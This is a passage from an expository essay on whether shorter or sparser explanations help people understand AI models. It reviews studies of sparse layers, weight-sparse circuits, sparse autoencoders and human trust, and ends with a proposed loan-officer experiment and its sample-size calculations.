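Trust is more justified when a system is more accurate, since one that is right 95% of the time is far above any of the break-even points calculated here. But to find the remaining errors, people need information that differs between right and wrong answers, which high average accuracy doesn't provide.

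In the Theta experiment, adding links to sources when there was no explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although people who check sources may also be more careful in general.

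An explanation can also contain evidence that it is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The extra text helped some people because it contained something they could check. With only three such explanations, though, the questions may account for part of the difference.

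The clinicians in Bussone's study asked to see the signs that counted against a diagnosis and other conditions that might explain the symptoms. These additions would make an explanation longer, but they would also give a doctor reasons to reject the diagnosis.

A lender that only wants people to trust a good system more may not need longer explanations. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, making a model interpretable did not reliably increase trust, while telling people how its predictions had turned out had a larger and more consistent effect. Neither improved people's own predictions by much. A lender could similarly show its officers which past recommendations led to repaid loans and which did not.

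## Does sparsity make neural networks easier for people to understand?

Most models in the earlier experiments were small enough to show on a screen. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and the features it learns rarely have plain meanings like "rents" or "wants over $10,000". Researchers try to make such networks easier to understand by making part of them sparse. They usually judge the result with a proxy, such as a count of parts or a score from a language model. Only a few have run tests with people.

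A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines them, and passes on new numbers called activations. Researchers impose sparsity in three places:

| Place | What is mostly zero | What a person can then read |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | Weights that link features to each answer | A short weighted list of features |
| Weights | Connections throughout the network | A small circuit that does one task |
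| Activations | Features that respond to a given input | A short list of active features |

### A shorter list in the final layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually works like the lender's points table, with a separate total for each possible answer. The points come from many features that the network has learned itself. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 of these features, and its ordinary "dense" final layer uses them all for every answer.

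Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features alone and refitted only the final layer. They used the elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with ridge regression's:

penalty = λ × [α × (sum of absolute weights) + (1 − α) × ½ × (sum of squared weights)]

The lasso part sets most of the weights to zero. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

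The researchers then tested people on Mechanical Turk. Each task showed pictures illustrating five of the features that a model used to recognise one class, along with each feature's weight, but not the name of the class. Participants chose which of three photographs best matched the class, and their answer counted as correct if the model had made the same choice. Over more than 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

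This is good evidence that a sparse final layer improves simulatability, but not that shorter explanations do, because people saw five features in both conditions. Five features make up much more of a layer that uses 25 than of one that uses 2,048. When Wong and colleagues limited each layer to its ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer classified 69.8% of images correctly and the dense one 58.5%. As with the refused loan, a short explanation works better when it omits few of the model's reasons.

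The sparse layer may also have picked features that were easier to recognise. In a language model that detected positive sentiment, the dense layer's second most important feature responded to negative words, while the sparse layer's top features responded to positive ones.

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for faults. They examined a model that labels comments as toxic. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating words about identity as signs of toxicity. With a sparse final layer, the researchers could see that the model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of some toxic comments changed the label. Because the researchers inspected the model themselves, the example shows what experts can find but doesn't show how well other people would do.

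A sparse final layer shows which features led to an answer, but not how the network computed those features. Showing how it computed them requires sparsity in earlier layers.

### Training a network with few connections

The OpenAI researchers behind *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The method has five steps:

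1. Start with an ordinary dense model.
2. After each training update, set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero. The share that survives shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
3. Write simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. There were 20 of these.
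4. For each task, search for the fewest nodes that can still do it. A node is a small component such as a neuron, and the search "deletes" a node by fixing it at its average activation. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
5. Count the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

By this count, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text.

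The 16-fold figure is a proxy for interpretability, and no outside participants tried to use the circuits. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, but they chose these three because they looked simple. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, so their explanation had let them predict new behaviour, which is a harder test of understanding than the circuit's small size.

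With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made the models' circuits smaller but their predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improved this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

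### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small, easy-to-read circuit can still misrepresent how the model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with simple stories instead of code. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search for small circuits could produce misleading ones.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In these sentences, a model can get the right answer by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The search often found circuits that used only the second rule. But the full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using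 the first rule.

Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. A circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. By removing the right parts, the search can apparently build a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

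These findings come from Drori's own inspection, not from tests with other people. They are evidence against the search method rather than sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and asked whether a single weight can be explained. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the description applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

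recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss ÷ increase in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only near verbs of speech reduces that increase to 0.002, a recovery of 0.8. To rule out vague descriptions, the researchers also restored the weight everywhere except near those verbs, which should reduce the loss very little. A description passed if it did well on both tests, applied to no more than half of the text, and kept working on new text.

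In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had descriptions that passed the test reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, although most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed. The test was entirely automatic, so it doesn't show that people would find the descriptions useful. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

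### Removing weights after training

Training a dense network and then removing most of its weights is a way to get a sparse network with less computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether removing weights makes decisions simpler in vision transformers, a common type of image model. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class.

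After pruning removed 70% or 90% of the weights, these circuits contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights than before. But this was only because the whole model had fewer weights. The circuits were no smaller as a share of the weights that were left, and they contained slightly more nodes:

| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
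| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

These measures are also proxies, because nobody tried to understand the circuits. A circuit with 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000 nodes, too many for a person to understand. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered the model's accuracy by about twenty percentage points.

The same objection could apply to OpenAI's 16-fold reduction, which also counts connections. But Drori counted nodes and still found that sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. Zhang suggests that training with few weights organises a network's computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a network already organised in another way. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different kinds of models and tasks. Zhang proposes testing it by training the same vision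 transformer with sparse weights from the start.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A single neuron in a dense network often responds to several unrelated things. One theory, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these patterns. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list.

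*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the layer's activations, h is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the numbers in the W and b terms, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the lasso penalty, applied to the features' activations instead of to a model's weights, and λ controls its strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too little sparsity leaves features that mix several things together and too much makes the reconstruction lose information.

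The lasso penalty matters because many lists of features could reproduce the same activations. Suppose two concepts never occur together, and the activation for one of them is (3, 0). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation becomes about (2.1, 2.1). Both versions contain the same information, and the squares add up to 9 in both. But the absolute values add up to 3 in the first version and 4.2 in the second, so the lasso penalty is lower for the first, which has one active feature per concept.

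Sparsity can also favour features that people don't want. In feature splitting, an autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. This can be helpful, such as when a feature for mathematical terms splits into features for different branches of mathematics. But one autoencoder learned dozens of features that all represented the letter P in different contexts.

### Counting bits instead of features

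Some researchers have proposed judging autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. They ask how many bits it would take to tell someone which features are active and how strongly. For a feature that is simply on or off, and is on with probability p, the average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose 10% of tokens come from French text and 10% from legal text, and the two are independent, so 1% come from French legal text. An autoencoder could have a feature for each, or it could split them into three:

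| Features | Average number active | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| "French" and "legal" | 0.20 | 0.94 bits |
| "French only", "legal only" and "French legal" | 0.19 | 0.95 bits |

The three features are sparser, but the two have a shorter description length and also seem more natural. If French and legal text overlapped more, with 5% of tokens being both, the three features would be better on both measures (0.15 active features and 0.86 bits). Giving a combination its own feature therefore shortens the description when the combination is common enough.

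Measuring description length also rules out extreme sparsity. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each activation takes B bits, the description needs at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits. An autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, needs about 1,400 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The sparsest option would be a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits, and nobody could learn the dictionary. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction loses some information and the other two methods don't.

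In a small test on handwritten digits, the autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole memorised digits, and less sparse ones had small fragments. The researchers judged this by looking at the features, so description length remains a proxy too. Miller found that immediate memory depends much more on the number of chunks than on the information in them, which is a reason to doubt that people's understanding depends on bits.

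### What automated judges prefer

Researchers usually have language models judge features when there are thousands to compare. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A judge then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the feature's score depends on how often the judge is right. In *C²R* (2026), the judge's answers matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time, so the judge seems a reasonable substitute for people on this narrow task.

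These scores only partly support using sparsity as a measure of interpretability. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compared autoencoders that allowed 32 or 128 active features. Two standard designs tended to score lower with 128, but a third, trained to work at many levels of sparsity, scored almost the same with either number. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined several autoencoders, which can greatly increase the total number of active features, yet the combination had a higher average score than a single enlarged autoencoder. How researchers train an autoencoder can therefore matter as much as how many features it activates.

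A high score may also be weak evidence that a network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such metrics could not separate trained networks from ones with random weights. A feature may be easy to describe because the text has an obvious pattern, such as a common word, even if the network has learned nothing about that pattern.

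Autoencoders also aren't the only way to get a sparse description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that many ordinary neurons in language models' MLP layers form as sparse a set of features as those of autoencoders. If so, sparsity alone isn't a reason to prefer the autoencoder's features, and researchers have to show that people or judges understand them better.

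### Birds with the wrong wings

Two studies from 2026 tested people on features in image models. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied concept bottleneck models, which score an image for named concepts, such as "black wings", and classify it using only those scores. Sparse versions use a few concepts per image. The researchers point out that these concepts may be wrong, because a model can learn to use the "black wings" score to signal something else.

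Two bird classifiers show that a sparser model can give less accurate explanations. One used about 6 of 312 concepts per image, but only 18% of those were present in the bird. The other used about 12, and 53% were present.

Panousis and Marcos therefore combined three quantities, each between 0 and 1, into a measure they call Clarity:

Clarity = 3 ÷ (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Sparsity is the share of concepts not in use, precision is the share of active concepts that are really present, and accuracy is how often the model classifies correctly. The harmonic mean of the three, an average that stays low if any of them is low, is 0.36 for the sparser bird classifier and 0.69 for the other.

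Fifty people each saw 30 images with the concepts that a model had used, and rated how likely it was that the model had classified the image correctly. The researchers call the average rating trust, although it measures belief in particular answers rather than confidence in the system as a whole. Across the models, it correlated with these measures as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
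|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

The correlation for sparsity is not statistically significant, but sparsity could still have an effect. The p-values imply that the researchers compared only eight models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Sparser models also tended to be more precise, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sparsity and precision. Still, sparsity added little once precision was known, since a version of Clarity without sparsity correlated with trust just as well.

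The study suggests that people care more about whether an explanation's parts are true than about how few there are. It doesn't show that their trust was deserved. People tended to trust the more accurate models less, although that correlation could easily be due to chance.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six image models. For every model, they used autoencoders that allowed 38 active features for each small patch of an image. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image, and others described the feature in words.

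On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. The number of active features can't explain this difference, since it was the same for every model. Models whose features responded to a smaller area of the image, such as one part of an object, had higher clicking scores (a correlation of 0.91) and descriptions that fitted the images better (0.99). This concentration is also a form of sparsity, but it concerns how much of the image a feature covers rather than how many features are active. With only six models, the exact correlations are uncertain, and the study didn't test whether changing the number of active features would make the features clearer.

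People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident when describing features from the model DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task and the second-lowest score for how well the descriptions fitted the images.

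## What experiment would tell the two views apart?

In most experiments so far, the longer explanation also covered more of the model, came in a different format or dealt with a different question. A decisive experiment would need to vary only the number of reasons and test predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

One cause is that researchers measure different things. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, usability and how well people perform with AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies and noted that researchers still don't agree on which properties to measure or how to define them.

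Studies that measure the same outcome also disagree. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Among the 7,706 participants in studies comparing AI advice with and without an explanation, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, that is less than one point. The improvement was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest.

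The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, but did not measure fit. The analysis also left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, the task where the evidence for sparse models is strongest.

Two other meta-analyses reached different conclusions about explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But those experiments may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers treat this result as exploratory.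 None of these three analyses compared long explanations with short ones.

On some tasks, an explanation can also add little. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating in advance the most an explanation could add. This limit is the difference between the best score anyone could get from all the available information and the best score obtainable from people's unaided answers.

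They applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing useful to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by two percentage points at most. An experiment on explanation length that used the second task would probably find no effect at any length.

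### Three hypotheses and what would refute them

Suppose the lender's model uses 15 yes-or-no facts. Each adds or subtracts one point, and the model approves anyone whose total is above zero. A loan officer sees 3, 7 or all 15 of the reasons and predicts the decision. If the facts are independent and equally likely to count for or against the applicant, she does best by going with the majority of the reasons she sees, and would be right 66% of the time with 3 reasons, 75% with 7 and 100% with 15. Real people will make mistakes and score lower.

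The rival hypotheses predict different patterns below those ceilings:

| Hypothesis | Prediction for 3, 7 and 15 reasons | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of about seven | Accuracy is lower with 15 than with 7, in every task | Accuracy with 15 is as high as with 7 |
| Relevant information | Accuracy rises from 3 to 7 and again from 7 to 15 | Accuracy stays level or falls when people get more relevant reasons |
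| It depends | The best length changes with the task, the person's knowledge and the time available | The same length is best in every condition |

If the limit is four, as Cowan argued, accuracy should already be falling at seven reasons. But a limit on memory alone wouldn't make accuracy fall. An officer who reads seven of the fifteen reasons and ignores the rest would still be right up to 75% of the time, so her accuracy would level off. It would fall only if the extra reasons distracted her or led her to confuse the ones she had read. Equal accuracy at 7 and 15 would refute both the fixed limit and the information hypothesis as stated here, and would suggest that people stop using reasons after a certain point.

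Three lengths can't distinguish a sudden drop at eight reasons from a gradual decline, so a test should also include 5, 6, 8 and 9 reasons.

If the model depends on only three of its facts, the information hypothesis instead implies that accuracy should be the same at all three lengths, because the other twelve reasons would add nothing. Researchers therefore have to calculate how much each reason contributes. When Guo and colleagues did this for features from a sparse autoencoder, the useful information stopped increasing after three features, but performance kept improving up to five, apparently because the first three had not been fully used. That test used a language model in place of a person, so people might behave differently.

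The third hypothesis is the hardest to refute, because almost any mixed result seems to support it. Its supporters would have to say beforehand which explanation length will work best for which readers and tasks. For example, they could predict that 15 reasons will be best for an auditor checking whether the model used a forbidden fact, and that 3 will be best for a newcomer who has ten seconds to predict a decision.

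### What else changes when an explanation grows

An explanation can become longer in at least three ways. The lender could add a reason, such as a short credit history. It could spell out a reason it already gave, replacing "rents" with "the model subtracts a point because you rent your home". Or it could add padding, such as "we consider every application carefully". Only the first changes the number of reasons, so a test needs versions that give 3 and 15 reasons in the same number of words.

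Testing an explanation with meaningless additions would also be useful. In the study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, according to the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues. Without the random version, readers might have credited all 10 points to the information in the explanation.

Longer explanations are also often more faithful to the model because they leave less out. If people do better with 15 reasons than with 3, they may be benefiting from completeness, and a complete three-reason explanation of a smaller model might help them just as much. An experiment that always explains the same large model can't rule this out.

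People may not perform best with the version they prefer, so asking for their preference doesn't solve the problem. A fixed fee also rewards people for hurrying, but a bonus for each correct answer would give them a reason to read. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, though this doesn't show that pay was the reason.

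Participants also need to know what counts as a good answer. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. Participants who don't know how often the system is wrong, or whether a bad loan costs more than a lost customer, have to guess, and their different guesses then look like differences in skill.

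Finally, researchers should not exclude people for struggling with a long explanation, as the decision-set experiments may have done. A comprehension test is safer if everyone takes it before the researchers assign explanation lengths, and if its questions don't depend on length.

### Simulated people and then real ones

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) have come closest to testing the third hypothesis, in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They used simulated people to predict which property of an explanation would help with a task, then tested the predictions on real people.

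The explanations were lists of weights showing how each feature affected a model's output. The researchers made some lists as faithful as possible, so that the weights reproduced the output closely. They made others sparse, others robust, so that similar cases received similar weights, and others both sparse and robust. Each simulated person was a small decision tree that learned the task from ten examples. One version of this simulated person imitated someone in a hurry and could add up only the two largest contributions to the output.

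The researchers chose four conditions in which the simulation predicted clear differences. They recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. The tasks involved imaginary aliens, as in the decision-set experiments. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples and answered 30 questions.

| Task | Predicted to be best | Result for all participants |
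|---|---|---|
| Say whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Say whether a risk score rises or falls after one change | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not clearly the other two |
| Predict whether the model calls an alien healthy | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful beat the sparse and robust kind, with no other clear differences |
| The same, under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

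The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Real people showed 7 of them, and no differences in the opposite direction. The top-scoring half of participants in each group showed 13 of the 17. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected these people by their scores on the same questions. Removing the low scorers narrows the spread within each group, which makes the remaining differences easier to detect.

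The groups were also small, with a median of ten people, or about five after excluding the lower half, so the study may have missed small but real differences. The clearest result is for the forbidden trait, where a sparse list could omit what people needed to see. This fits the idea that an auditor needs a fuller explanation than someone who only wants the main reason.

Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether sparsity helps people predict a model's output. They report that sparse explanations worked better than faithful ones under time pressure (p < 0.01), apparently among the higher scorers, but the difference was not significant across all participants. In their examples, the faithful explanations had up to four non-zero weights and the sparse ones had two, so the study provides little evidence for choosing between 7 reasons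 and 15.

Simulation is still an easy way to find out whether an experiment could work. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant before recruiting anyone. If that participant would do equally well with every version, the task can't distinguish the hypotheses.

### A design using loan decisions

The first step is to separate length from completeness. The lender could build models of several sizes, all working by the same rule of one point per fact, and explain some completely and others only in part:

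| Reasons shown | Complete explanation | Best possible accuracy | Partial explanation | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3-fact model | 100% | 7-fact model | 75% |
| 7 | 7-fact model | 100% | 15-fact model | 75% |
| 15 | 15-fact model | 100% | 31-fact model | 75% |

Every partial explanation has the same ceiling because each model has one more than twice as many facts as the explanation shows. Setting one hidden fact aside as a tie-breaker leaves equal numbers of shown and hidden facts. The two groups point to the same decision half the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The shown facts therefore point to the right decision in ½ + ¼, or 75%, of cases.

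Comparing groups down a column shows the effect of length when completeness is constant, and comparing them across a row shows the effect of completeness when length is constant. Adding a group that sees 3 reasons from the 15-fact model would complete the earlier test in which added reasons bring added information. All the reasons should be true of the model, so that people don't also have to deal with false ones.

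Familiarity is harder to vary fairly, because loan officers know more about lending than students do but also differ from them in age, training and patience. A better experiment would randomly split loan officers into two groups and show both the same model with different labels. One group would see rent and missed payments, and the other would see invented alien traits with the same values. Half of each group would have a time limit.

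Each officer would then judge 20 applicants whose loans have already ended, so the researchers know who repaid. The system's advice would be right for 15 applicants and wrong for 5, and the officers would know this rate in advance. Some of the wrong advice should come from mistakes the officers can catch, such as an income that doesn't match the attached payslip. The researchers could put half of these mistakes in reasons that appear in every list and half in reasons that appear only in the longer lists. If officers miss more of the first kind when the list is longer, the extra reasons are distracting them. Officers who catch the second kind are benefiting from having more to check.

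The experiment would record how well officers can simulate the system, how much they trust it and how long they spend on each applicant. It would also record how often they approve the applicants who repaid and refuse those who didn't, and how often they reject the system's wrong advice. The simulation questions should come last and use different applicants, to avoid the anchoring that may have affected the apartment experiments.

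### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using the usual 5% significance level. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing 70% from 75% takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 answers per group. Distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 290, so halving the difference more than quadruples the number of answers needed.

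Answers from the same person are not independent, however. In one of the tasks used by Nofshin and colleagues, some people got nearly all 30 questions right while others got about 15, the score expected from guessing. Thirty answers from someone who has misunderstood the task are worth much less than single answers from thirty people. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers have to multiply n by:

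1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 2.9. The 1,250 independent answers become 3,625 answers from about 180 people per group, and the 290 become about 840 answers from 42 people. If the correlation is 0.3, the 180 people become about 420. A pilot study could estimate the correlation before the main experiment.

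The groups in these calculations can combine several conditions. To compare 7 reasons with 15, researchers can pool people with and without a time limit, as long as both lengths have the same mix. But the third hypothesis is about how the effect of extra reasons differs between conditions, which takes more data to detect. Testing whether eight extra reasons help people by five points more when they have plenty of time requires about 2,500 independent answers in each of four groups. With the same correlation of 0.1, that is about 1,450 people in total.

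### When no difference is the prediction

Critics of sparsity who want to show that people do just as well with 15 reasons as with 7 need more than a statistically insignificant difference. Suppose each group gives 290 independent answers, and accuracy is 70% with 7 reasons and 72% with 15. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so the longer explanation could be noticeably worse or much better.

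An equivalence test addresses this by checking whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researchers first choose a margin, such as five points either way. They then run two tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of at least five points and one against a gain of at least five. The explanations count as equivalent only if the results rule out both, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. In the example, the interval runs from about −4 to +8, so the test would be inconclusive.

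If people are right 70% of the time with either explanation length, a study needs about 1,440 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy differs by less than five percentage points. With a margin of two points, it needs about 9,000. The lender should set the margin according to how serious mistakes are, because a five-point drop in accuracy means five more wrong decisions for every hundred applicants.
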